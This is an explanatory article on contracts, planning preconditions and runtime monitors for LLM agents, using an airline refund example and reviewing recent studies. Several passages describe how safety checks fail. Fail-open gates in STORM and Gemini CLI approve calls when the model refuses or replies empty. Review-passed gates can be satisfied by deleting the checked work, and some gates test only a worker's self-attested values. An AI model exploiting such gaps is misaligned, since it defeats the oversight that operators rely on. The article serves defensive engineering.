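# Design by contract, planning preconditions and runtime verification for language-model agents

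## What are contracts, action models and runtime monitors?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next action. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with named arguments, such as `refund(booking = "B17")` sent to an airline's payment system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service among the settings where such agents already work, and unauthorised payments among the irreversible actions they can take.

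For a customer-service agent that cancels bookings and issues refunds, some conditions should hold before it pays anyone, and others should hold afterwards. Long before language models existed, computer scientists had ways to write such conditions precisely enough for a machine to check. Software engineers use contracts, planning researchers use action models, and runtime verification researchers use monitors. The conditions look similar in all three, but they serve different purposes.

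### The refund as a contract

The basic notation is the Hoare triple, which Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced for proving things about programs. Its modern form is {P} C {Q}. P is the precondition, C is a piece of program and Q is the postcondition, and the whole means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. For the refund:

{B17 is cancelled, approved and not yet refunded} `refund(B17)` {B17 is refunded}

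Hoare's axiom for assignment gives a way to calculate preconditions. Whatever must be true of a variable after it takes a new value must already be true of that value beforehand. Suppose the refund function consists of the single statement `returned := returned + amount`, where `returned` is the money the customer has already had back on this booking. The airline wants `returned ≤ price` to hold afterwards. Replacing `returned` in that condition with the right-hand side of the statement gives the precondition `returned + amount ≤ price`. A customer who paid 200 euros and has had 150 back can have at most 50 more. If the airline makes only full refunds, `amount` equals `price` and the precondition simplifies to `returned = 0`, which means the airline must still hold the whole payment.

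Triples can also be chained when the postcondition of one operation is the precondition of the next. Running the operations in order then leads from the first precondition to the last postcondition, so one can reason about a long series of tool calls one call at a time. A triple guarantees nothing when P is false. It also does not guarantee that C finishes, so a refund function that hangs forever satisfies its triple. Hoare noted that a proof about a program holds only if the language's implementation conforms to the axioms.

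*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) uses this logic to divide work between pieces of code. It treats a call as an agreement between a client, which makes the call, and a supplier, the routine that carries it out. Each side has obligations that benefit the other.

| Party | Obligations | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Client (the caller) | Call `refund` only for a cancelled booking with an approved refund and a payment the airline still holds | The customer gets the full price back |
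| Supplier (the refund routine) | Credit the customer with the price and mark the booking as refunded | No need to deal with active, unapproved or already refunded bookings |

In Eiffel, the programming language that Meyer built around the idea, the contract is part of the routine's own text. It would look roughly like this:

```
refund (b: BOOKING)
  require
    b.cancelled
    b.approved
    b.payment_held
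  ensure
    b.refunded
    not b.payment_held
    b.customer.credit = old b.customer.credit + b.price
```

The `require` clause contains the precondition, the `ensure` clause contains the postcondition, and `old` marks a value from when the routine began. A contract can also include invariants, which are conditions that apply to every booking, whichever routine last changed it. An example is that every refunded booking must be a cancelled one. Every new booking must satisfy the invariant and every public routine must preserve it, though it may be false temporarily while a routine is running.

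The bottom right-hand entry of the table matters most. If the precondition fails, the routine has no obligations, so it may do nothing, crash, or pay the wrong sum. Meyer therefore makes it an absolute rule that a condition goes either in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, never in both. This conflicts with "defensive programming", the habit of checking everything everywhere, which Meyer thinks adds complexity and therefore bugs. Under a contract, exactly one party is responsible for each condition, and that party need not always test it. If `cancel(B17)` has just finished, and its postcondition is that B17 is cancelled, the caller can continue without checking.

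Relying on the caller's test is safe only while nobody else is changing the data, as Meyer concedes in a note on concurrent programs. Otherwise, a condition can be true when the caller tests it and false by the time the routine starts. For example, a human clerk might refund B17 in the seconds between the agent's look-up and its call.

For Meyer, a contract violation is always the sign of a bug, in the client if a precondition fails and in the supplier if a postcondition fails. A compiler setting determines whether contracts are checked while the program runs, and Eiffel checks only preconditions by default. If checking is on, a violation raises an exception, which interrupts normal execution and hands control to error-handling code. Otherwise the contract has no effect on the run, so it cannot stop an action such as a refund. Current tools also let users turn checking off. Sismic's *Design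 by Contract for statecharts*, part of the manual for a library that models systems as states and transitions, describes both a `PreconditionError` and a setting that ignores contracts.

### The refund as a planning action

Planning researchers write down preconditions and effects so that a program can work out what to do. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. Each action had a name with parameters, a precondition and two lists. The add list held the facts the action made true, and the delete list held those it made false or doubtful. Any fact on neither list stayed as it was.

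That convention was the main advance in STRIPS. In an earlier system, by Green, the programmer had to supply axioms for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that a box stays put when the robot walks across the room. The program might then have to prove again after each move that the box had not moved. This is the frame problem, and STRIPS avoided it by listing only what each action changes.

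PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for such descriptions. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, drew it up for a planning competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. The refund in PDDL is short:

```
(:action refund
  :parameters (?b - booking)
  :precondition (and (cancelled ?b) (approved ?b) (payment-held ?b))
  :effect (and (refunded ?b) (not (payment-held ?b))))
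```

Here `?b` stands for any booking. `(refunded ?b)` is an add effect, and the `not` marks a delete effect. Because the action deletes `payment-held`, which is also a precondition, no plan can refund the same booking twice unless some other action restores the payment. The action leaves out the amount of money because the simplest part of PDDL can only express facts that are true or false. Most planners support that part and little more, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

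A set of such descriptions is an action model. Two further actions are enough to give a planner something to do.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel` | active | cancelled | active |
| `approve` | cancelled | approved | nothing |
| `refund` | cancelled, approved, payment-held | refunded | payment-held |

At the start B17 is active and the airline holds the payment. The goal is `(refunded B17)`. A symbolic planner, meaning a program that searches an action model for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, can work backwards:

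1. Only `refund` adds the fact `refunded`. Of its preconditions, `payment-held` is true already, but `cancelled` and `approved` are not, so they become subgoals.
2. Only `approve` adds `approved`, and it needs `cancelled`.
3. `cancel` adds `cancelled`, and it needs `active`, which is true at the start.

The plan is therefore to cancel, approve and refund, in that order. STRIPS turned unmet preconditions into subgoals in much this way. A planner can also search forwards, trying in each state only the actions whose preconditions hold there, though Nilsson and Fikes thought a purely forward search impractical for a robot with many possible moves. Neither search can produce a plan that calls `refund` while B17 is unapproved.

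*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) points out that classical planners offer two guarantees that a language model does not. They are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they find a plan whenever one exists. But "valid" here means valid in the action model. In the table above, `approve` always succeeds, whereas a real supervisor may refuse. The meaning of `approved` in PDDL comes entirely from the actions that change it and the facts in the initial state. Deciding whether it is true of the actual booking B17 is called grounding, and it has to happen outside the planner.

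Unless the model's author declares otherwise, PDDL makes the closed-world assumption that any fact missing from the initial state is false. This prevents a refund when no approval is recorded, but it can also allow a refund that a precondition containing "not" was meant to block. Suppose the airline adds the precondition `(not (disputed ?b))` to avoid refunding customers who have already asked their bank to reverse the charge. If the bank has a record of a dispute over B17 but nobody has copied it into the initial state, the planner treats B17 as undisputed and plans the refund.

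Ghallab and colleagues intended PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they change. Company policy is an odd fit for this, because an unapproved refund is impossible in the model even though the real payment system may accept one.

### The refund under a monitor

If the system allows actions that the policy forbids, something has to watch what the agent does. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies a given property. A monitor is the device that does this checking; it reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. For an LLM agent, the trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results. Monitoring does not require knowing how the agent makes decisions, so it suits systems whose internals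 nobody can analyse.

Take the rule "no refund before approval" and a short trace:

| Step | Tool call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up(B17)` | inconclusive |
| 2 | `cancel(B17)` | inconclusive |
| 3 | `refund(B17)` | false |

Leucker and Schallhart insist on the middle verdict. To call the rule "true" after step 2 would be misleading when the very next call can break it. Had step 3 been `approve(B17)`, the verdict would have become true and stayed true whatever came later. It would stay true even if the agent then refunded B17 twice, since double payment needs a rule of its own. It would also stay true if the supervisor withdrew the approval a minute later. The rule concerns the history of the run, whereas the `b.approved` of the contract concerns the present state of the booking, and the two can come apart. (Researchers usually write rules about order in temporal logic, a notation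 for what happens before, after or until something else.)

Strictly speaking, runtime verification only detects violations. To prevent one, the monitor has to sit between the agent and the payment system and check each call before it takes effect. Schneider analysed such mechanisms in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). They follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. They can be very simple. A monitor for the refund rule needs only two states: "unapproved", which has no transition for a refund, and "approved", which does. Each booking needs its own copy of the monitor, or the approval of B17 would also allow a refund of B18.

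Schneider also proved that a mechanism that knows only the steps so far can enforce only safety properties, and not even all of those. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this precisely in *Defining Liveness*. If a run breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair the breach. "No refund before approval" is a safety property, and the trace above breaks it at step 3. The claim of a Hoare triple is also a safety property, where the bad thing is starting with the precondition true and finishing with the postcondition false.

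"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a different type of rule, an obligation (computer scientists say "liveness property"). No unfinished run can conclusively break it, because the money may still arrive later. Even after a week without payment, the monitor's verdict is still "inconclusive". Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. Schneider gives the example of access to a shared resource, where "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property but "nobody waits longer than a fixed time" is. Similarly, "paid within five days of approval" fails at a definite moment. The monitor can then report the failure, but it can't get the refund paid by halting the agent.

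Alpern and Schneider showed that every property of a run is a safety property combined with a liveness property. "Handle the refund correctly" therefore has a safety part, which a monitor may be able to enforce, and a liveness part, which it cannot. Schneider observed that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so an agent that turns away every customer and never calls a tool satisfies all safety rules.

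Suppose, finally, that B17 is cancelled and nobody has approved a refund, but the agent proposes the call `refund(B17)`. Under a contract, the failed precondition means that the caller has a bug and the routine isn't required to behave correctly. If someone has switched checking off, the money may still go out. In a planner, the failed precondition rules out the action at that point in the search, but an agent that acts without consulting the planner can still make the call. A monitor in front of the payment system blocks the call regardless of who is at fault, but the customer still needs an answer.

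## What can a contract mean when one party is a language model?

Suppose the airline's program passes a customer's message to a language model and asks which booking the message concerns and what the customer wants. The program is now the client and the model is the supplier. A reasonable postcondition is that the reply names a booking belonging to this customer and gives an intention from the list `cancel`, `change` or `neither`. If the supplier were an ordinary routine, a programmer could study its code and show that it meets this condition. But a model's replies vary from run to run, and a stray sentence in the customer's message can alter them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the postcondition of a model call never holds by construction, but only where the surrounding program checks it.

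### Contracts and input filters

In the official Eiffel tutorial (2001), design by contract applies between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. If a customer types a negative amount into a form, the program should catch it with an ordinary `if`, because bad input is expected. Meyer likewise leaves foreseeable special cases to the program's normal logic.

A language model is software, and the program calls it much as it would call a routine, but the tutorial's reason for letting programmers switch off contract checking doesn't apply to a model. In a system without bugs, contracts always hold, so the checks make no difference. But even if every line of the airline's program is right, a check on the model's replies will sooner or later catch a bad one, so removing the check changes what the system does. The program should therefore treat a reply as input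 and filter it as it would data from a web form, with checks that stay on.

Under what Meyer calls the No Hidden Clauses rule, a client that meets all the stated obligations is entitled to the stated benefits. Meeting a precondition on a model call guarantees nothing about the reply, though the precondition can still prevent pointless or dangerous questions. The airline's program can send the model a complete message in the right format and still get a wrong answer. Meyer also lets one routine replace another only if it accepts at least as many calls and delivers at least as much. This rule can't be applied when a vendor replaces a model with a newer version, because the old version came with no guarantee to compare the new one against.

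A proper contract is still possible one level up. The airline can put the model call and its checks inside a routine, say `read_request`, which works as follows:

1. It sends the customer's message to the model.
2. It checks that the booking in the reply exists and belongs to this customer, and that the intention is on the list.
3. If a check fails, it asks the model again, up to three times in all.
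4. If the third reply also fails, it raises an exception.

The rest of the program can rely on `read_request` as it would on any other supplier. Eiffel has a `retry` instruction for the third step. For the fourth, the tutorial requires a routine to either fulfil its contract or fail openly, and calls missing the contract but returning as if it had succeeded "the worst possible way to handle an exception". But the guarantee covers only what the second step checks. A reply of `cancel` for B17 passes even if the customer wrote "please don't cancel B17 yet".

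### The dispute over Ariane 5

Whoever writes such a wrapper also has to think of the right conditions, which is harder than it sounds. The best-known case in the contract literature is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) traces the failure to the guidance software, which had to convert a number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer. The number exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767, nothing caught the resulting exception, and the on-board computers crashed.

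The code came from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven risky conversions and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, after an analysis showed that those numbers could never get too large. The analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory.

Jézéquel and Meyer call this a "reuse specification error". The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They propose stating it as a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and say that design by contract would probably have prevented the crash. Their argument relies mainly on reviewers, who would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 exceeded the limit. They did not expect the check to run in flight, where computing time was short.

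Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that this account depends on a long chain of events going right. The developers thought the overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. The version that Jézéquel and Meyer wrote with hindsight also has faults. It takes an integer as its argument, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before it would have reached the check. It also sets no lower limit, so it would accept any negative number. Reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile, which the specification for the guidance unit deliberately left out. In Garlington's view, an integrated test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without any contracts.

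Jézéquel answered that the article had been "much less ambitious" than the critique supposed, and Meyer, in a Usenet post of August 1997, denied having presented design by contract as the only method that could have found the flaw. Garlington's objections don't undermine the advice to write an assumption down next to the code that relies on it, but they do weaken the "probably yes", which depends on the author already knowing which assumption matters. Developers who build programs around a model face the same difficulty. A developer who has only seen a model reply in well-formed sentences may never think to write a check for anything else.

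### What 496 call sites check

Weng and colleagues looked for such omissions at 496 LLM call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. They treated each call as the command C in a Hoare triple and sorted its conditions by whether they apply before the call, in the prompt, or after the reply. They also graded each condition by how strictly the program enforces it.

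| Assurance level | What the program does | Refund example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never verifies it | The prompt forbids refunds without approval | A model error, or an instruction hidden in text the model reads |
| Code-checked | Tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | The program looks up the approval before paying | A bug in the check |
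| Capability-bound | Withholds the means of breaking the rule | The model has no refund tool | Nothing, if no other tool can move money |

The harder task was to find the conditions that programmers had left out. Reading the code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace there, just as the Ariane code contained no sign of the limit it depended on. Weng and colleagues therefore had separate LLM agents reconstruct two contracts for each call site:

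1. A specification agent reads the call site and describes what it is for, without mentioning how the code does it.
2. A derivation agent sees only this description and works out the expected contract. It may add a condition only if it can give an example of a failure that the condition would prevent, and only if the condition excludes no legitimate reply.
3. An extraction agent sees only the code and lists the conditions that the program actually imposes.
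4. A comparison agent checks the two lists against each other and marks each expected condition as satisfied or as a gap.

Weng and colleagues keep the derivation agent away from the code because, they say, an analyst who reads the code first tends to miss whatever it leaves out. Three of the researchers made 17,428 judgments of the agents' work, reviewing most steps in full and the two largest by sample.

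The code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions had a gap. Only 5.3% of the sites satisfied their whole contract, and the typical site met a third of it. Most gaps were partial, meaning the program tested the right property but only for some values or along some paths.

The gap between what programs enforced and what was needed was widest for replies. Code enforced 97% of the conditions that programs placed on replies, but 72% of the conditions that the replies needed were unmet. Programs mostly tidied up the text, checked that it parsed and retried after errors. They rarely checked whether the content was acceptable, such as whether the model had chosen one of the available actions. Only a quarter of the conditions for which the expected contract called for a capability boundary, which limits what the model can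 do, had one.

The 5.3% figure partly reflects the 63%, because an all-or-nothing score will be low whenever gaps are common. For example, if each site has four conditions and each condition independently has a 37% chance of being satisfied, all four will hold at only about 2% of sites (0.37⁴). The 63% depends on judgments about what each site needs, and Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might include slightly different conditions. Still, 15% of the expected conditions had no counterpart in the code, so the reconstruction did find conditions that the code could not have suggested.

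The researchers screened the gaps for security consequences and ruled out 83% of them, often because the gap arose before there was any reply to misuse or because a later check caught the bad value. From the rest, they kept the gaps where enforcing the missing condition would have prevented or limited the harm, grouped these into 60 faults and tried to trigger each one. They succeeded with 38. A small change to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases but closed the fault completely in only 23. They couldn't trigger the other 22, in 15 cases because the model, or a safety mechanism of the service running it, refused to produce the harmful value. A developer who switches models may lose that protection even if the code stays the same, much as the guidance software lost the protection of Ariane 4's trajectory.

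### A gate that looks for "No"

One of the call sites has an inadequate check. STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it, first asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests exactly "Yes." or "No. The input violates reason" followed by a number from 1 to 4. The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No". STORM rejects the topic if it does, and returns "Approved" for any other reply, even one in neither requested form.

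| Model's reply | Starts with "No"? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `Yes.` | no | approved |
| `No. The input violates reason 2` | yes | rejected |
| `no, the input violates reason 2` | no | approved |
| `I can't help with that request.` | no | approved |
| (empty) | no | approved |
| `Nothing wrong with this topic.` | yes | rejected |

The first two rows are the replies the programmer expected, and the gate handles both correctly. In the next three, it approves a topic that the model did not approve. In the last row, it rejects a topic that the model approved, because "Nothing" also begins with "No". If the airline applied the same test to a model's answer about whether a refund complied with its policy, it would pay the refund whenever the model refused to answer.

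Rejecting every output except exactly "Yes." would repair the gate. The code would then guarantee that STORM never approves a topic without a "Yes." from the model, but the model could still be wrong about whether the topic is appropriate.

Weng and colleagues call the underlying mistake fail-open handling, and they found a more elaborate case in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An optional safety check asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The code allowed the call if the reply was empty or did not parse, or if the request to the model failed. Two further guards would have blocked the call on an error, but the check turned errors into ordinary approvals before they could reach those guards. The Eiffel tutorial warns against this kind of silent failure.

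### Contracts that hold with a probability

Some of an airline's requirements for its agent, such as a polite tone, have no sharp boundary and can tolerate an occasional lapse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that allow for this and cover a whole session. Each contract has preconditions on the starting state, invariants on every later state, rules about every action, and recovery steps. An invariant or rule can be hard or soft. "Never pay out more than the price of the booking" would be hard, meaning that a single violation breaches the contract. "Stay polite" would be soft, meaning that the agent may break it briefly if it soon recovers, for instance after a reminder.

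Because nobody can promise that a model will always comply, Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of a given length if two statements are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

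If p = 0.95, δ = 0.1, k = 3 and the contract has ten soft constraints, the agent may break one of them, because 90% still hold. If it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to satisfying at least nine. It must meet this soft-constraint requirement throughout the session in at least 95% of sessions, and it must break no hard constraint in at least 95% of sessions. It could meet both requirements together in as few as 90% of sessions.

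Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance of an unrepaired violation is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step and at most 0.05 over 100 steps, so at least 95% of sessions end with every violation repaired.

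The 37% is the chance of having no violations, though, while the 95% is the chance that any violations are repaired. Repair may be good enough for a lapse in politeness but not for an excessive refund, and the definition rightly gives no credit for recovery from a hard violation. To keep a hard constraint for 100 steps with 95% probability, an agent has to comply at each step with probability 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995, which allows roughly one violation in 2,000 steps. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, whereas a model that has misread the refund policy at one step is likely to misread it at the next.

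Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract. The proof assumes that drift D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is the strength of correction, and the last term is random noise. The push and the correction cancel when D = α/γ, so average drift settles at that value, which is 0.2 when α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the result follows from the equation. But nothing known about language models implies any of the equation's assumptions: that the push never changes, that correction grows in proportion to drift, and that the noise is Gaussian with a constant size.

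The equation also predicts that average drift should approach its final level quickly at first and then flatten out. In tests with 12-turn conversations, it did nearly the reverse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. Bhardwaj takes the results as confirmation because drift stayed below an alert threshold, but GPT-5.2's drift was still rising when the conversations ended, which is poor evidence of a ceiling.

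The main experiment is also hard to call a success. Seven models gave financial advice with and without a contract, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had kept the rules. On average, they satisfied 83% of the soft constraints with a contract and 98% without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that previously went unseen. But the same evaluator scored both sets of conversations, so it should have found such violations in both. It counted about six soft violations per session with a contract and 0.1 without.

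Compliance with hard constraints was slightly higher with a contract, at 97.3% against 96.1%, but the software only logged hard violations. This falls short of the code-checked level in the call-site study, which requires the program to reject or repair a bad value. By default, the accompanying library also only reports soft violations, leaving the response to whoever deploys it. It needs another program to supply facts such as a tone score, so it does not handle grounding itself. Bhardwaj has a patent pending on the system and offers the code and benchmark only subject to intellectual property clearance, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

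### A judge that the agent cannot reach

Agent Behavioral Contracts have no separate postconditions, and any final state that satisfies the invariants counts as good. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, makes the postcondition central. It observes that Meyer's suppliers are pieces of code whose behaviour one could in principle know. If the supplier is an agent about which one assumes nothing, the paper argues, a precondition cannot bind it, so the contract has to be a postcondition, judged by a party that the agent cannot reach.

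Their design has a worker, which is the agent, a gate, which is the judge, and a budget that limits the number of attempts. The gate counts as independent of the worker under three conditions:

- The gate and the worker are separate objects.
- The gate never reads the worker's own account of what it did.
- The gate's code is in files that the worker cannot change.

The worker makes an attempt and the gate inspects the result. If the gate rejects it, the worker tries again until the budget runs out. An agent's announcement that "the refund is complete" has no effect, because no branch of the procedure reads it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a run can finish with the status "done" only if the gate has recorded a pass. They also say the proof does not establish whether the work deserved to pass.

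That reservation mattered in Bhardwaj and colleagues' own catalogue of loops, where they found 47 gates that a worker could satisfy by removing the thing the gate was supposed to check. All 47 were in code that had passed review and shipped. They call such a check vacuous. A gate that tests whether every refund in a file has an approval will pass an empty file, so an agent can satisfy it by deleting the refunds. The STORM gate has a similar weakness, since an empty reply counts as approval. Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe self-attestation, where the worker supplies the value that the gate tests. If the agent itself fills in the `approved` field, a gate that reads the field tests only the agent's own claim.

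After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work, and the gates accepted none. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3%. The first score was perfect because they had repaired the gates against the same kinds of damage that the test used. Garlington had made a similar point about Ariane, that the person who writes a check may share the blind spot that caused the fault. Separating the worker from the gate stops the worker from tampering with the verdict, but it does not make their errors independent, especially if language models wrote both.

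The repeated attempts also assume that the agent can redo its work, such as a document or a piece of code. But a gate that checks a refund after payment can only report the loss, so it has to treat the proposed tool call as the finished work and check it before the payment system receives it. The postcondition on the model's reply then becomes the precondition of `refund`.

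## Do preconditions on individual tool calls make agents more reliable?

When an agent calls a tool, the model is the client and the supplier is ordinary code, such as the airline's `refund` function. This code can have a contract in Meyer's full sense, but the tool definitions agents normally receive have no field for one.

### What a tool schema leaves out

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. Its specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lists what a tool definition can contain: a name, a title, a description, icons, schemas for the input and output, and some annotations. The input schema gives the names and types of the arguments. For the refund, the core of the definition might be:

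```
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund a booking",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "booking": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["booking"]
  }
}
```

This schema rules out a call with no booking, or with a number in place of the booking's name. It allows `refund("B17")` whether or not B17 is cancelled, and it allows `refund("banana")`. It also doesn't record that the call moves 200 euros out of the airline's account. A developer can explain all this in the description, but that only helps if the model follows it.

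The payment server can also run its own tests and return an error. The standard distinguishes such "business logic errors" from malformed requests and recommends showing them to the model so it can correct itself. This protects the money if the airline has written the test. But the agent learns about the condition only when a call fails, and no other program can use the condition to choose between tools.

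The annotations come closest to describing effects. They include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These hints describe the tool in general, not a particular call, so they can't distinguish an approved refund from an unapproved one. A server can also deliberately supply false hints. The protocol's official blog therefore recommends relying on a mechanism that can enforce whatever must be true.

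Schema errors account for a small share of faulty tool calls, at least for coding agents. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs and found 9,595 calls that assumed something false about the environment. Only 12.7% of these broke the tool's schema. In 43% the agent had the wrong file, path or directory, and in another 42% it relied on Python code that was missing or had a different name. The researchers found these calls by looking for failures, so the count leaves out calls that ran without error but should never have been made, such as an unapproved refund.

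### A refund through ToolGate

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool t a contract in the form of a Hoare triple, {P} t {Q}. The system keeps a symbolic state, a list of trusted facts that each have a name, a value and a type. For booking B17, the state might contain the booking's name (text), its price of 200 (a number), and the true-or-false entries `cancelled` (true), `approved` (false) and `payment_held` (true). The precondition P is a test on this state, and the postcondition Q is a test on the state together with whatever the tool returns.

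Suppose the customer asks for the money back. ToolGate proceeds as follows:

1. The model decides that it needs a tool and describes what the tool should do.
2. A small embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, retrieves the ten closest tools, and a second small model ranks them.
3. ToolGate removes every tool whose precondition is false in the current state.
4. The model fills in the arguments for a remaining tool, and ToolGate runs the call.
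5. If the result satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate adds it to the state and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one.

In the third step, the surviving tools share out the probability of those removed:

p\*(t) = p(t) · [P holds for t] / (sum of p over all tools whose P holds)

The bracket is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the ranking gives `refund` 0.6, `approve` 0.3 and `look_up` 0.1, `refund` drops to 0 because the approval is missing. Rescaling the other two gives `approve` 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and `look_up` 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Once a supervisor approves the refund, `approved` becomes true and `refund` passes the filter. The model supplies the argument `B17`, the payment system returns an amount of 200, and the postcondition holds because this equals the price. ToolGate then records the booking as refunded.

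ToolGate tests the precondition before the model chooses any arguments, so the test can establish that the booking in the state has an approval, but not that the model will name that booking. If the model writes `B18` by mistake, the call still goes ahead. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines preconditions over the arguments and the state together, so a precondition can require approval for the booking named in the call.

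The fifth step is worse for refunds. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a weather service returns the temperature in New York but not the humidity. The postcondition requires both, so ToolGate discards the answer and asks a second service. This is harmless for weather reports, but suppose the payment system refunds B17 and its reply omits the amount. ToolGate discards the reply, still records the payment as held, and moves on to the next suitable tool, perhaps `bank_transfer`. That tool's precondition is true in the state ToolGate has recorded, so the customer gets the money twice.

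Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem, assuming that the contracts are sound and the starting state is consistent. They define a step as safe if any result that ToolGate accepts satisfies the postcondition and updates the state as specified. Since ToolGate accepts only results that satisfy the postcondition, this part of the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. The guarantee covers ToolGate's own records. Whether they match the payment system depends on the contracts and on where the first entries came from. ToolGate builds its initial state from the user's request and the conversation, so the airline would have to prevent a customer from setting `approved` to true by writing "my refund was approved yesterday".

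### ToolGate's results and its contracts

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 programming interfaces with tasks that use them, and on three parts of MCP-Universe, where agents work with real servers. The strongest competitor was ToolChain\*, which searches for a chain of tools without checking formal conditions. These are the percentages of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

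| Tasks | ToolChain\* | ToolGate | ToolGate without preconditions | ToolGate without postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G1 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| ToolBench G2 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 82.8 |
| ToolBench G3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 79.2 |
| Location navigation | 30.0 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 25.5 |
| Repository management | 39.4 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 33.5 |
| Financial analysis | 85.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 79.6 |

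Without its preconditions, ToolGate does about as well as ToolChain\*, so the preconditions account for roughly all of its lead. Removing the postconditions lowers performance by about twice as much or more. Postconditions failed most often because a tool had reported success but returned nothing, which an agent could easily mistake for progress.

ToolGate's lead is small in absolute terms. The last three rows cover 45, 33 and 40 tasks, so its advantage there is two or three tasks per row, and any one of these differences could be due to chance. But ToolGate completed more tasks than ToolChain\* in all six groups with each of the four models tested.

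ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on MCP-Universe, 17.6% for failing preconditions and 11.8% for failing postconditions. Only 4.1% of calls were rejected because an earlier step was missing, as when an agent issues a refund without approval. The larger precondition categories were invented values, such as the identifier of a file that does not exist (8.4%), and badly formatted requests (5.1%). The published algorithm tests preconditions before the model generates any arguments, so it is hard to see how a precondition could catch an invented argument, and Liu and colleagues don't explain this.

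The ToolGate paper also doesn't say, in its main text or appendices, who wrote the contracts. It mentions extracting "structured functional representations" from the tools' documentation, but not whether people or a model did this, or whether anyone checked the results. The example contracts in the appendices use simple tests that ordinary code can run, such as `exists(location)` for a precondition and `has_field("results")` for a postcondition. Even the "semantic" part of the weather contract only checks that the temperature and humidity are numbers and the condition is text. A precondition like `exists(location)` adds little to a schema that already lists `location` as a required argument, and it is much simpler than one like "this booking has a valid approval".

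### Learning contracts from documentation and logs

An airline with a dozen tools can write its contracts by hand, but this becomes laborious with hundreds of tools that keep changing. Babu and Iyer (2026) asked in *Contract2Tool* whether a language model could write them instead. Their contracts are simpler than ToolGate's. Each lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and an optional cost. The model proposes a contract based on evidence about the tool, and a program then translates the proposal into a fixed vocabulary of facts and rejects anything that doesn't fit.

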